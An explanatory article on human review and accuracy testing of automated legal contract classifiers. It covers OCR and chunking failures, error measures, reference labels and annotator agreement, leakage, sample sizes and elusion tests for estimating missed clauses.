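# Human review and accuracy monitoring for automated classification of legal contracts

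## What a contract classifier does and how its errors are counted

A contract classifier assigns a contract, or a passage in it, to one or more predefined categories. A category may be a type of document, such as a lease, or a type of clause, such as an exclusivity clause, in which one party promises to deal only with the other. Law firms, companies and public bodies use classifiers when they hold more contracts than their lawyers can read.

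The best-known use is due diligence, in which a buyer's lawyers check a company before their client buys it. The seller puts its contracts into an online archive called a data room, and the lawyers look for terms that would hurt the buyer, such as a change-of-control clause that lets a customer leave once the company has a new owner. Landlords, tenants, purchasing departments and governments run similar searches over leases and supplier contracts already in force. In 2025, for example, the engineer Sahil Lavingia wrote a tool to pick out dispensable contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. He told the news organisation ProPublica that 30 days was too short to review 90,000 contracts by hand.

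Contract classifiers are also used in consumer protection. *A Survey of Classification Tasks and Approaches for Legal Contracts* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 50 terms-of-service documents from online platforms in which annotators marked 8.6% of the clauses as potentially unfair to consumers. In a collection of 179 leases, 2.3% of the clauses were risky (1,242 of 53,232). The clauses a lawyer wants to find are usually rare, which affects several of the error measures below.

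### Whole contracts, clauses and exact words

The coarsest task is to label a whole contract. Muir and Reich (2021), in *Using Machine Learning to Improve Public Reporting on U.S. Government Contracts*, trained classifiers on almost 4 million purchase records to match each purchase to an entry in the government's list of products and services. In due diligence, the label determines which specialist receives the document. *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built with a German law firm, that sorts documents into 72 types.

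A finer task is to label a single clause. In the survey by Singh and colleagues, a lease clause that obliges a party in breach to pay half a year's rent has the label "Damage-Risky", because the fixed sum may be unrelated to the actual loss. A clause can have several labels. For example, a sentence on how the parties may amend or waive their agreement belongs under both amendments and waivers.

The third task is to extract the exact words. *CUAD* (2021), a public dataset of contracts with expert labels, frames this as predicting where the relevant passage starts and ends. The output for an exclusivity clause is the clause itself, which the lawyer can check against the contract. Extraction also yields a label for the whole contract, since a contract counts as flagged for exclusivity if the system extracts an exclusivity clause from it.

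### From the file to the lawyer's screen

Suppose a supply agreement with an exclusivity clause on page 14 was signed on paper and later scanned. The scan is an image, so software must first turn it into text by optical character recognition (OCR). A contract created as a digital file needs no OCR, but software still has to recover its paragraphs, tables and reading order.

Some files fail at this step. Hübers and colleagues give unreadable and locked files a separate label, NO_ACCESS. Without it, an unreadable contract would go unflagged, just like a contract with no exclusivity clause.

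Subtler failures produce text that still looks plausible. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) shows a contract in which "ninety (90)" was struck through, leaving a delivery deadline of 60 days. The OCR software read every character correctly but dropped the line, so the text became "ninety (90) sixty (60) days", and a language model working from it attributed the contradiction to drafting errors. In the paper's tests on documents whose formatting carries meaning, OCR accuracy averaged 82.9%, but a question-answering system that used the resulting text answered correctly only 52.8% of the time. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) records a contract whose effective year changed during extraction, and an output that broke off before the next section. In the supply agreement, losing page 14 causes a miss, meaning that the clause is present but the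 classifier does not flag it. The classifier raises a false flag if a deleted exclusivity clause reappears as live text.

The next step is to split the text into passages, because many models accept only short inputs. The model evaluated by Tekin (2026) in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* takes at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the software moves an overlapping window along the contract. Without the overlap, a cut could split the exclusivity clause in two. Splitting at clause boundaries avoids such cuts, but the boundaries are hard to find because contract layouts vary widely. Begnini, Vicente and Souza (2026), in *A Two-Stage Architecture for NDA Analysis*, used a language model to split the text this way, but it had difficulty reproducing tables and headers. Splitting too finely also harms results. Roegiest, Hudek and McNulty (2018), in *A Dataset and an Examination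 of Identifying Passages for Due Diligence*, found that a method that treats a contract as a sequence of sentences did substantially better than one that judges each sentence alone.

Newer language models can process a whole contract, but Hübers and colleagues still divide long documents into overlapping chunks of several pages because these models become less reliable as the input grows. They then use a further model call to reconcile the answers. The Veterans Affairs tool used a cruder method. According to ProPublica, it passed only the first 10,000 characters of each contract to the model, so a clause on page 14 would have been left out.

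The model then scores each passage for each category, such as exclusivity, and the system flags the contract for a category if any passage scores at or above that category's threshold. In the model that Tekin examined, the score is the difference between the model's raw output for a passage and its raw output for "no answer". This score is not a probability, and a threshold that suits one category may be useless for another. Tekin therefore used 62 contracts to set a threshold for each category, choosing the highest value that still recovered 90% of the passages the experts had marked. The 62 contracts had no source code escrow clauses, so that category had no threshold, and the system returned nothing for it, missing all five such passages in the test contracts. In 12 other categories, no threshold reached the 90% target, so Tekin's rule used the lowest one available. For some of those categories,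 the system then produced output for every test contract that lacked the clause.

Finally, the flag appears on a lawyer's screen, preferably beside the passage that triggered it. The software of Hübers and colleagues searches the contract for each passage the model quotes and highlights only those it finds, so a made-up quotation gets no highlight. The lawyer can confirm, edit or reject each finding, but an early mistake can still get past this check. In the same system, the confirmed document type determines which questions go to the model, so if a lawyer confirms the wrong type for the supply agreement, the system may never search it for exclusivity.

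### Trained classifiers and prompted language models

A trained classifier learns its categories from labelled examples. Begnini and colleagues took a model with some grounding in legal language and trained it further on 3,714 clauses from non-disclosure agreements, which three legal specialists had sorted into 14 categories. About 49% of the labels were for a leftover category of miscellaneous clauses, and Begnini and colleagues had to adjust the training to stop the common categories from crowding out the rare ones. A model of this kind outputs a score for each category but no explanation. It cannot recognise a category missing from its training labels, and adding one means labelling more clauses and training again. Its operator has to control the training labels, stored weights and thresholds.

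A general language model needs no labelled clauses, because the operator describes the categories in a prompt and can add one by writing another description. *ContractEval* (2025) gave models the full contract and a question for each category, with an instruction to return only the relevant sentences or the words "no related clause". Hübers and colleagues have their model return more: an answer, an explanation, the supporting passage with its page number, and a tag that marks the answer as copied, inferred or not found. The wording of the prompt is part of the classifier and needs the same control as the weights of a trained one. ProPublica reported that the Veterans Affairs prompt did not define "core medical/benefits", although the decision on a contract depended on that term. The model's settings also affect accuracy. When Hübers and colleagues switched on GPT-5.4's step-by-step reasoning,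 its first choice of document type was right for 98.1% of the files in a data room of 76, up from 84.2%. Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), who work for Onit, point out in *A Few Good Clauses* that if the model runs on a vendor's servers, the operator also depends on the vendor for the version in use and for how long it stays available. Onit develops a competing product, a smaller language model trained on contract labels that a customer can run on its own machines. It returns answers and supporting passages much as a prompted model does, so the trained and prompted approaches overlap.

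### Counting the errors

Suppose a company has 10,000 contracts, and 500 of them contain an exclusivity clause. Its classifier flags 90% of those 500 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,500.

| | Clause present | Clause absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 correct flags (TP) | 190 false flags (FP) | 640 |
| Not flagged | 50 misses (FN) | 9,310 correctly left alone (TN) | 9,360 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

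The letters are the usual abbreviations for true and false positives and negatives. All the common measures come from these four counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all contracts that contain the clause | (TP + FN) / all contracts | 500 / 10,000 = 5% |
| Recall | Share of contracts with the clause that the classifier flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 450 / 500 = 90% |
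| Precision | Share of flagged contracts that do have the clause | TP / (TP + FP) | 450 / 640 = 70.3% |
| Elusion rate | Share of unflagged contracts that do contain the clause | FN / (FN + TN) | 50 / 9,360 = 0.53% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 900 / 1,140 = 78.9% |
| Accuracy | Share of all contracts that the classifier gets right | (TP + TN) / all contracts | 9,760 / 10,000 = 97.6% |

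Accuracy is the least useful of these figures. A classifier that never flags anything is right about all 9,500 contracts without the clause, so its accuracy is 95% even though its recall is zero. The classifier that found 450 of the clauses scores only 2.6 points higher.

A classifier can have a low elusion rate and still miss a large share of the contracts with the clause, because the unflagged pile is large. For example, an elusion rate of 0.53% among 9,360 unflagged contracts means 50 missed contracts, a tenth of all those with the clause. The rate is hard to interpret without the prevalence, which is the elusion rate of a classifier that flags nothing.

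Precision changes with prevalence even when the classifier stays the same. Write *r* for recall, *p* for prevalence and *f* for the share of clause-free contracts that the classifier wrongly flags. Then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If only 100 of the 10,000 contracts had an exclusivity clause, the same classifier would produce 90 correct flags and 198 false ones, and its precision would fall from 70.3% to 31.3%. Precision measured on a test set where exclusivity clauses are common is therefore a poor estimate of precision on a portfolio where they are rare.

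Error counts also depend on whether one counts contracts or passages. The company counts contracts. If a contract has two exclusivity clauses and the system finds one, that is a correct flag when counting contracts, but one hit and one miss when counting passages. Tekin obtained a precision of 8.2% under the *CUAD* scoring rules, under which each expert-marked passage counts once, however many outputs match it. In the same output, 20.3% of the text strings that the model returned matched a marked passage, which is closer to what a lawyer reading down the list would experience.

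### What a miss costs and who sees it

F1 gives equal weight to misses and false flags. A classifier with 450 correct flags, 190 misses and 50 false flags would have the same F1 as the company's, but few lawyers would consider the two equally good. After a false flag, someone has to open the contract and see that the clause is not there. At five minutes each, the company's 190 false flags take about 16 hours to check. A miss has no immediate effect, but the company may later sign with a second supplier in breach of a promise to the first, or a buyer may discover after the purchase that the business it bought cannot sell to half its market. For this reason, *Effectiveness of In-Context Learning for Due Diligence* (2025) describes the search for such passages as "an extremely high-recall task".

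Lowering the threshold finds more of the clauses but also brings in more false flags. If a miss does as much damage as 100 false flags, lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each additional clause found brings fewer than 100 additional false flags. In other cases, a false flag can do more damage than a miss. When the Veterans Affairs tool raised a false flag, it marked a needed contract as dispensable. The safeguard was the staff, who later corrected the tool's errors, according to what Lavingia told ProPublica.

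The two errors also differ in whether review reveals them. A lawyer who reads the 640 flagged contracts will find the 190 false flags and can calculate precision from them. The 50 misses are among the 9,360 contracts that nobody opens, so the lawyer can't tell how many there are. Reading the flagged contracts cannot raise recall, but it can lower it. If the lawyer mistakenly rejects one in ten correct flags, 405 of the 500 clauses remain and overall recall drops to 81%. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, make the same calculation for document review in litigation, where a search with 85% recall followed by reviewers with 85% recall finds only 72% of the relevant documents.

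People are poor at judging how much they have missed. Grossman and Cormack recount a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched the files of a case about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average, they had found 20%. Grossman and Cormack observe that people often take high precision as a sign of high recall, and 79% of the documents retrieved in the experiment were relevant. A quick look through the company's unflagged contracts would not reveal much either. At an elusion rate of 0.53%, a lawyer who opened 100 of them at random would have about a 59% chance of finding no exclusivity clause.

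## How lawyers produce the reference labels

The counts for the company's 10,000 contracts depend on knowing which 500 contain an exclusivity clause. In practice, lawyers determine this by reading contracts and recording what they find. Their answers are the reference labels, and every recall or precision figure comes from comparing the classifier's outputs with them. An operator who has a language model grade the outputs still needs lawyers' answers to check the grader. If the lawyers overlook a clause that the classifier finds, the classifier's answer counts as a false flag. If the classifier overlooks it too, its answer counts as correct.

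### Building CUAD

*CUAD* (Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset) contains 510 contracts of 25 types, with 13,101 labelled clauses in 41 categories. The Atticus Project, a non-profit organisation of legal experts, built it with machine-learning researchers. The contracts come from EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's public archive of company filings.

The rules for recognising the categories run to more than 100 pages. Exclusivity, for example, includes a promise to buy all of one's requirements from a single supplier and a ban on selling to third parties, even if the ban applies only after the contract ends. Exceptions to such promises are a separate category.

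Law students did most of the labelling, after 70 to 100 hours of training with videos, workshops, quizzes and sample contracts. They read the contracts and marked the clauses in eBrevia, a contract review program, then searched by keyword for clauses they had missed. They exported the marked clauses into reports, went through them one category at a time, and highlighted any that looked mislabelled. Experienced attorneys then reviewed the reports and, where necessary, discussed a label with the students until they agreed.

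The attorneys and students then used eBrevia's AI to list "extras", meaning clauses that it had assigned to a category but no person had labelled. They added the correct ones and repeated the search until nearly all the remaining extras were wrong. Finally, volunteers added yes/no answers for the categories that needed them. *CUAD* values all this work at over $2 million, based on at least four reviews of each of the 9,283 pages at $500 an hour.

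This procedure is better at removing wrong labels than at finding missing ones. A clause wrongly marked as exclusivity kept that label only if both the students and the attorneys missed the error. A clause that nobody had marked did not appear in the reports, so after the keyword search only eBrevia was likely to find it. The keyword search and eBrevia could both have missed an exclusivity promise in unusual wording. *CUAD* gives no figure for how often the labellers agreed before they discussed their differences.

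### Labels from headings and labels on fairness

*LEDGAR* (Tuggener, von Däniken and colleagues, 2020) avoided the cost of manual labelling by using the contract drafters' own headings as labels. Software searched 117,578 contracts from EDGAR for paragraphs that open with bold or underlined words followed by a full stop or colon. It took those words as the label and the rest of the paragraph as the provision. This produced about 1.85 million provisions with 183,622 different labels. Removing duplicates and rare labels and merging singular and plural forms left 846,274 provisions and 12,608 labels. Some synonyms remained, such as "withholding taxes" and "tax withholding".

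*LEDGAR* has no figure for agreement between annotators, because each label records only the heading the drafter chose. A heading may also leave out part of what a paragraph does. If a supply agreement's exclusivity promise appears under the heading "Orders and Delivery", it will not be labeled as exclusivity in a dataset of this kind.

Headings also change meaning from one type of contract to another. Tuggener and colleagues trained classifiers on their own data and tested them on non-disclosure agreements that three legal professionals had labelled, matching 46 labels by name. The best F1 was 0.52, compared with 0.76 for the best classifier trained on the professionals' labels. Some of the gap may arise because the professionals labelled sentences rather than paragraphs, but Tuggener and colleagues also found labels with the same name and different meanings. For example, the consequences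 of termination may be destroying confidential data under a non-disclosure agreement and uninstalling the software under a licence.

Labelling the terms-of-service collection described by Singh and colleagues required legal judgement as well as finding the relevant clauses. In *CLAUDETTE*, Lippi, Palka and colleagues (2018) graded clauses of eight kinds in this dataset as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair to consumers under EU law. They marked a clause that sends a consumer's lawsuit to a foreign court as clearly unfair because the European Court of Justice had ruled on such clauses. They always marked a company's right to change its terms unilaterally as potentially unfair because the court had not yet ruled on it. The middle grade therefore partly reflects the state of the law, and a later ruling could make the label out of date even if the contract stays the same.

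### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

If two lawyers label the same clauses without consulting each other, the simplest measure of agreement is the share of clauses on which they give the same answer. This figure has the same weakness as accuracy. When a clause is rare, two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

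kappa = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*),

where *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected if each lawyer gave the same number of yes and no answers but distributed them at random. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two lawyers check 1,000 clauses for exclusivity.

| | Lawyer B: yes | Lawyer B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
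| Lawyer A: yes | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Lawyer A: no | 20 | 920 | 940 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

They agree on 960 clauses, so *A* is 96%. Each says yes to 6% of the clauses. By chance, both would say yes to 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of them and no to 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36%, so *C* is 88.72%. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.65.

The lower figure gives a better idea of the problem. The lawyers agreed on only 40 of the 80 clauses that at least one of them considered exclusive. A classifier that matched lawyer B's answers perfectly would have a recall of 67% if lawyer A's answers were the reference labels.

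Researchers have not settled on how high kappa should be. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), a study of how courts reason, also obtained 0.65 and called it "substantial agreement", following Landis and Koch's 1977 scale. Krippendorff's stricter standard for alpha, a related statistic, requires at least 0.8 for sufficient agreement and allows tentative conclusions from 0.667. Kappa also depends on prevalence. With the same 40 disagreements but equal numbers of yes and no answers, it would be 0.92.

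### How often lawyers agree

Agreement is highest when labellers share detailed rules. The labellers in *Annotation and Classification of Relevant Clauses in Terms-and-Conditions Contracts* (2024) adapted their categories from *CUAD*, labelled one contract each, and discussed their differences to refine the rules. They later reached a kappa of 0.92 on a fifth of the clauses from ten contracts. *CLAUDETTE* (2019), the published version of the unfair-terms study, reports a kappa of 0.871 for two people who carefully studied its guidelines and then independently labelled ten new contracts. It gives no figure for the original 50 contracts because the three people who labelled them had worked too closely together for a fair test.

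Legal validity can be harder to judge. For *AGB-DE* (2024), a collection of clauses from German consumer contracts, experts judged whether each clause was void. Their initial assessments agreed in 76% of cases. This is raw agreement, so the kappa would be lower.

Lawyers may also agree that a clause is present but disagree about where it begins and ends. In *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence* (2019), Roegiest and McNulty had nine lawyers review 50 contracts for five topics. The lawyers agreed on the general location of relevant text more often than reviewers in other studies had, but less on its extent, and their level of due diligence experience made no strong difference. Models that were each trained on one lawyer's labels agreed with one another about as much as the lawyers did. For *Contract Discovery* (2019), annotators selected passages in bond prospectuses, non-disclosure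 agreements and charities' annual reports, and their agreement was 0.76 on a form of F1 that gives partial credit for overlap. Disagreement about boundaries matters less to the company in the example, which only needs to know whether a contract contains the clause.

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024), staff at outsourcing firms agreed perfectly on the issues in a set of contracts, while Cronbach's alpha was 0.72 for senior lawyers and 0.77 for junior lawyers. The outsourced staff may have agreed because they followed the same checklist. Cronbach's alpha measures consistency and tends to rise with the number of reviewers, so these figures are not comparable with kappa.

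Many legal datasets come with little information of this kind. *I beg to differ* (Braun, 2023) surveyed how dataset makers handle disagreement among annotators. According to *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024), the survey covered 29 publications and found an average Cohen's kappa of 0.76. It also found that explanations of the labelling process were often missing or said only that a legal expert had done it.

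### Mistakes and real disagreement

Lawyers may label the same contract differently because one of them made a mistake or because they interpret a clause differently. A lawyer who skips a page and misses an exclusivity clause would probably correct the label on a second look, but rereading will not settle a disagreement about what counts as exclusivity. For example, if a customer promises to buy 90% of its supplies from one company, one lawyer may call this exclusivity because it shuts out most competitors, while another may disagree because the customer can still buy elsewhere.

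Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022) make a similar distinction in *Annotation Error Detection*. They call a label incorrect if there is a single right answer and the label differs from it, and an item ambiguous if at least two labels are valid. Ambiguous items become a problem for scoring when labellers treat similar ones differently, for example by counting the 90% promise as exclusivity in one contract but not in the next. They report that about 2% of the labels in several widely used general-language datasets were wrong, and sometimes more than 5%.

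*Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* describes an attempt to separate the two causes of disagreement. Eight law students worked in groups of two or three, and each group labelled 200 legal provisions for its own set of categories. The researchers then told the students where they disagreed, but not what the others had chosen, and let them revise their answers. For prohibitions, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.49 to 0.71, which suggests that many of the differences were mistakes. For legal powers it rose only from 0.25 to 0.35, and for rights it fell from 0.50 to 0.46. The students often had difficulty deciding whether an instruction to member states created a duty or a power.

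One researcher then reviewed the remaining conflicts, intending to correct only labels that broke the guidelines. Agreement rose above 0.8 in most categories. The researchers doubted this result because the reviewer had probably applied his own interpretation to unresolved questions. High agreement after such a review is therefore weak evidence that the categories are clear.

### What wrong labels do to the scores

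Suppose the lawyers mislabel 1% of the company's contracts that have an exclusivity clause and 1% of those that do not. They overlook the clause in 5 of the 500 contracts that have it and record it in 95 of the 9,500 that do not, so their labels show 590 contracts with the clause. A perfect classifier flags the 500 real ones, of which 495 are labeled correctly. Its recall appears to be 495 / 590 = 83.9%, because the 95 contracts that the lawyers wrongly labeled as having the clause count as misses.

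The company's own classifier is affected in the same way, if its errors are unrelated to those of the lawyers.

| | True value | Value measured with the faulty labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier: recall | 100% | 83.9% |
| Perfect classifier: precision | 100% | 99.0% |
| Company's classifier: recall | 90% | 75.8% |
| Company's classifier: precision | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| Company's classifier: elusion rate | 0.53% | 1.52% |

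Measured recall drops most because the clause is rare. When lawyers mislabel 1% of the many contracts without the clause, they add a large number of false cases relative to the 500 contracts that have it. If only 100 contracts had the clause, the lawyers would label 99 of them correctly and wrongly mark 99 others as having it, so a perfect classifier would appear to have a recall of 50%.

If the lawyers' only errors are overlooking 50 of the 500 clauses, the perfect classifier keeps its recall of 100%, but its precision falls to 90% because 50 of its correct flags count as false positives. *CUAD*'s procedure seems more likely to leave errors of this kind.

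### Improving the labels

Written definitions help most with borderline cases that come up repeatedly. For example, the company could add a rule that a promise to buy 90% of one's supplies from a single seller counts as exclusivity. The students who labelled EU legislation went through more than ten rounds of training, and the researchers updated the guidelines during that time. The researchers also gave each group only some of the categories, because the students had made more mistakes when looking for everything at once.

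Having two lawyers label each contract independently exposes mistakes that one would miss, but it doubles the cost. *AGB-DE* used a single annotator per clause for the full collection, despite 24% disagreement in the initial round. In *ACORD* (2025), a dataset for finding model clauses to use in drafting, one student and two experienced attorneys scored each item, and a panel of three to six lawyers settled the disagreements.

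When lawyers settle their disagreements by agreeing on a label, the company should also keep their original answers, since the agreed labels don't show which clauses were difficult. It can then report the classifier's results separately for contracts on which the lawyers disagreed. Leaving those contracts out would make the test set easier to classify than the company's real portfolio.

Lawyers can save time by rechecking only the contracts where a model and the label disagree. Klie and colleagues review several methods, including one that trains a model on part of the data and compares its predictions with the labels on the rest, so that the model cannot repeat a wrong label it has learned. Used this way, the company's classifier would disagree with the labels on about 335 of the 10,000 contracts. Rereading those would correct about 98 of the 100 wrong labels, provided that the lawyers got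 them right the second time.

The result is much worse if the lawyers and the classifier tend to miss the same clauses. Suppose the lawyers miss 40 unusually worded clauses and make no other errors, and all 40 are among the classifier's 50 misses. The labels then show 460 contracts with the clause, and the classifier's recall appears to be 450 / 460 = 97.8% instead of 90%. Rechecking the disagreements will not change this figure, because the labels match the classifier's output on all 40.

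Correcting only disagreements can raise a classifier's measured recall and precision, but never lower them. The search for extras in *CUAD* has a similar bias, since it added only clauses that eBrevia had found. The company should therefore also have a lawyer read a random sample of the contracts on which label and classifier agree, without seeing either answer. In the example, a sample of 500 from the 9,350 contracts in which neither the lawyers nor the classifier had found the clause would contain only about two of the 40 missing clauses.

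## Testing a classifier before release

A release test estimates how many clauses a classifier will miss and how many false flags it will raise. The company in the example doesn't know that 500 of its 10,000 contracts contain an exclusivity clause, so it has to estimate recall from the limited number of contracts its lawyers can label. Much of the method comes from litigation, where parties search large archives for documents relevant to a case and may have to show a court that the search worked.

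### The order of a release test

The company should first decide how it will use the output. If its lawyers will read only the flagged contracts, nobody will catch a clause the classifier misses, so the test has to focus on recall. If the lawyers were going to read every contract and use the flags only to decide which to read first, a miss would only delay the review of that contract, and a much lighter test would be enough.

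Next, the company freezes the version, including the model, prompt, thresholds, OCR software and category definitions. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reported in 2024 that it had raised the average accuracy of language models in contract review from 74% to 95% by adjusting the components around them. A test of one configuration is therefore weak evidence about another. The company also freezes the scoring program. When Tekin corrected a scoring program's rules for matching outputs to expert-marked passages and reset one threshold, measured recall on the same stored outputs rose from 77.7% to 82.2%.

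The company then draws a random sample from the contracts that the classifier will process. Every contract, including poor scans and locked files, needs the same chance of selection. If someone removes the unreadable files first, the test will not count the contracts that the classifier misses because it cannot read them.

Lawyers label the sample without seeing the classifier's output, because a lawyer who sees "no clause found" may read less carefully. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, recommend a second pass in which the lawyers see the classifier's answer wherever it differs from theirs and may change their labels, with every change logged. (Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells document review software.) Because the lawyers recheck only disagreements, this pass can raise the classifier's score but never lower it,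 so the company should report the results from before and after.

The company scores each category separately, since a good average can hide a category in which the classifier finds nothing. It compares each result with a pass mark recorded before anyone saw the results. A named person then signs off the release. The sign-off record should state the classifier version, contracts and use that the test covered, the results with their margins of uncertainty, and the changes that would require a new test. Ahmadia and colleagues include a new prompt, an updated model and a substantially different set of documents among those changes.

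With a prompted language model, the company can do all this before it pays to process the whole portfolio. In the sequence Ahmadia and colleagues describe, experts "develop" the prompt by writing it and trying it on a small, varied set of documents, "validate" it on a random sample, and then "apply" it to everything. Ahmadia and colleagues usually recommend another test at the end, because the documents may have changed in the meantime and lawyers may have overridden some of the model's answers.

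### Leakage between training and test contracts

Leakage occurs when information about the test contracts reaches the model, or the people who configure it, before the test. It makes the model look more accurate than it is. The obvious case is a contract that appears in both the training and test sets.

Shared templates have a similar effect. Suppose 60 of the company's exclusivity clauses come from its own standard distribution agreement, and the contracts containing them are split evenly between the training and test sets. The classifier then only has to recognise a paragraph it has already seen 30 times. Its score on those contracts doesn't measure how well it will handle a clause drafted by a new supplier's lawyers. The company should therefore keep all contracts that share a template or counterparty in the same set.

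An exception applies when the company only wants to sort the contracts it already holds. The contracts outside the training set share templates with the ones inside it, so a random sample of the contracts outside the training set gives the right accuracy figure for that portfolio. The figure will not hold for contracts that arrive later from new counterparties.

Templates can also reduce the amount of information in a test, because the classifier may make the same errors on contracts that share a template. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for approving AI agents for business use that calculates uncertainty by customer or account when cases come in groups. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of contracts per group and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same group. If 139 test contracts come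 in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so the test provides as much information about future counterparties as roughly 46 unrelated contracts would.

Information from the test contracts can also leak into prompts and thresholds. Someone who has read the contracts may unintentionally write a prompt that suits them. Ahmadia and colleagues repeat an earlier protocol's rule that the prompt writer should not label the test documents or learn what is in them. The company therefore needs a development set for adjusting prompts and thresholds, separate from the test set and any training set.

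Language models learn from text on the internet, which raises a further problem with testing them on public contracts. Both the contracts in *CUAD* and the experts' answers are online, so a good score may partly reflect memory. Even for the small public model in Tekin's test, the documentation did not show which *CUAD* contracts its developer had used for training. The problem is milder if only the documents are public. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that in 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP compared two review methods on about 45,000 documents from a public archive on the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. A language model may have been trained on those documents, but not on the answers, because an expert labelled a sample for the study. The company's own unpublished contracts are safer for testing than either set, provided that nobody has used them to train the model.

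### Why a vendor's test does not transfer

A vendor's accuracy figure may be wrong for the buyer even if the vendor tested its product carefully. Suppose 300 of the company's 500 exclusivity clauses are in digital files and 200 are in old scans. The classifier finds 288 of the 300 (96%) and 162 of the 200 (81%), or 450 in all. A vendor that tested it only on digital files would report a recall of 96%, but the company would get 90%.

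Exclusivity clauses may be rarer in the buyer's contracts than in the vendor's test set, which lowers precision. The vendor may also define exclusivity more narrowly than the buyer does, or may have tested a different prompt. Tuggener and colleagues found that the same label can mean different things in different types of contract.

A vendor's results can help a buyer rule out weak products. The buyer should ask which version the vendor tested, where the contracts came from, how the vendor defined each category, and how many of the contracts contained each type of clause. The buyer needs to test the classifier on a sample of its own contracts before deciding whether to release it.

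### How many contracts to label

The precision of a recall estimate depends on the number of contracts in the sample that contain the clause. The usual formula is

*n* = 1.96² × *R*(1 − *R*) / *d*²,

where *R* is the expected recall, *d* is the margin of error and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. For a recall of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139. Only 5% of the company's contracts contain an exclusivity clause, so its lawyers would have to label about 139 / 0.05 = 2,780 random contracts to find 139 of them.

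If the company has no idea what recall to expect, the cautious choice is to enter 50%, which means the sample must contain 385 relevant documents. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that litigators often quote this figure as the size of the whole sample. At 5% prevalence, the company would need to sample 7,700 contracts to get 385 relevant ones.

Accuracy estimates from small samples have wide margins of error. Tekin points out that a classifier that finds 27 of 30 clauses has a measured recall of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 74.4% to 96.5%. Among the 102 *CUAD* test contracts, only nine of the 41 categories had at least 30 contracts with the clause and 30 without it. Only two had at least 40 of each.

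A classifier that finds the clause in all 60 test contracts containing it may still miss about 5% of such clauses in use. If the true miss rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* contracts with the clause is (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. For *n* = 60, this chance falls to 5% when *q* is 4.9%. When a test finds no misses, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 / *n*, an approximation known as the "rule of three".

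To decide whether to release a classifier, the company usually needs only a lower limit on its recall. The table shows how many contracts the company must test, all containing the clause, to be 95% confident that recall is at least 90%. The number depends on how many clauses the classifier misses.

| Misses in the test | Contracts with the clause | Random contracts at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
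| 0 | 29 | 580 |
| 1 | 46 | 920 |
| 2 | 61 | 1,220 |
| 3 | 76 | 1,520 |
| 7 | 129 | 2,580 |

A classifier must score above 90% in the test to show that its recall is at least 90%. It can miss at most seven of 139 contracts, which is a measured recall of 95%. A classifier whose true recall is exactly 95% would pass only about 60% of the time.

### The elusion test

Labelling 2,780 random contracts is wasteful if the lawyers are going to read all 640 flagged contracts anyway. They will then know that 450 of the flags are correct, and only the number of misses will be unknown. They can estimate it with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the unflagged contracts and count the clauses they find.

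Reviewing the flagged contracts, however carefully, cannot replace checking unflagged ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* by comparing two portfolios with identical flagged contracts. None of the unflagged contracts contains the clause in the first portfolio, while all of them do in the second. A lawyer who reads only the flagged contracts would label them the same way in both cases, so no calculation from those labels can set an upper limit on the number of misses.

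Suppose the company's lawyers read 1,000 of the 9,360 unflagged contracts and find five exclusivity clauses. The estimated elusion rate is 0.5%, which implies about 47 misses among all 9,360 and a recall of 450 / 497, or 91%. The exact 95% interval for the elusion rate runs from 0.16% to 1.16%. That is roughly 15 to 109 misses, so recall is between 450 / 559 and 450 / 465, or about 80% to 97%.

This range is wide because it rests on only five contracts. In a similar litigation example from Ahmadia and colleagues, lawyers read 1,500 discarded documents and find ten relevant ones. Recall could then be anywhere from 41% to 83%.

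Even a sample with no misses leaves recall uncertain. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that 59 unflagged contracts with no misses are enough to show with 95% confidence that the elusion rate is at most 5%. A limit of 2% requires 149 contracts, and a limit of 1% requires 299. But 1% of the company's unflagged contracts is 93 contracts, so recall could still be as low as 83% after a sample of 299 with no misses. If the classifier had found 90 clauses instead of 450, recall could be below 50% with the same sample result. Such a sample is also hard to get. With 50 misses among the unflagged contracts, the company has only about a 20% chance of drawing 299 without finding one.

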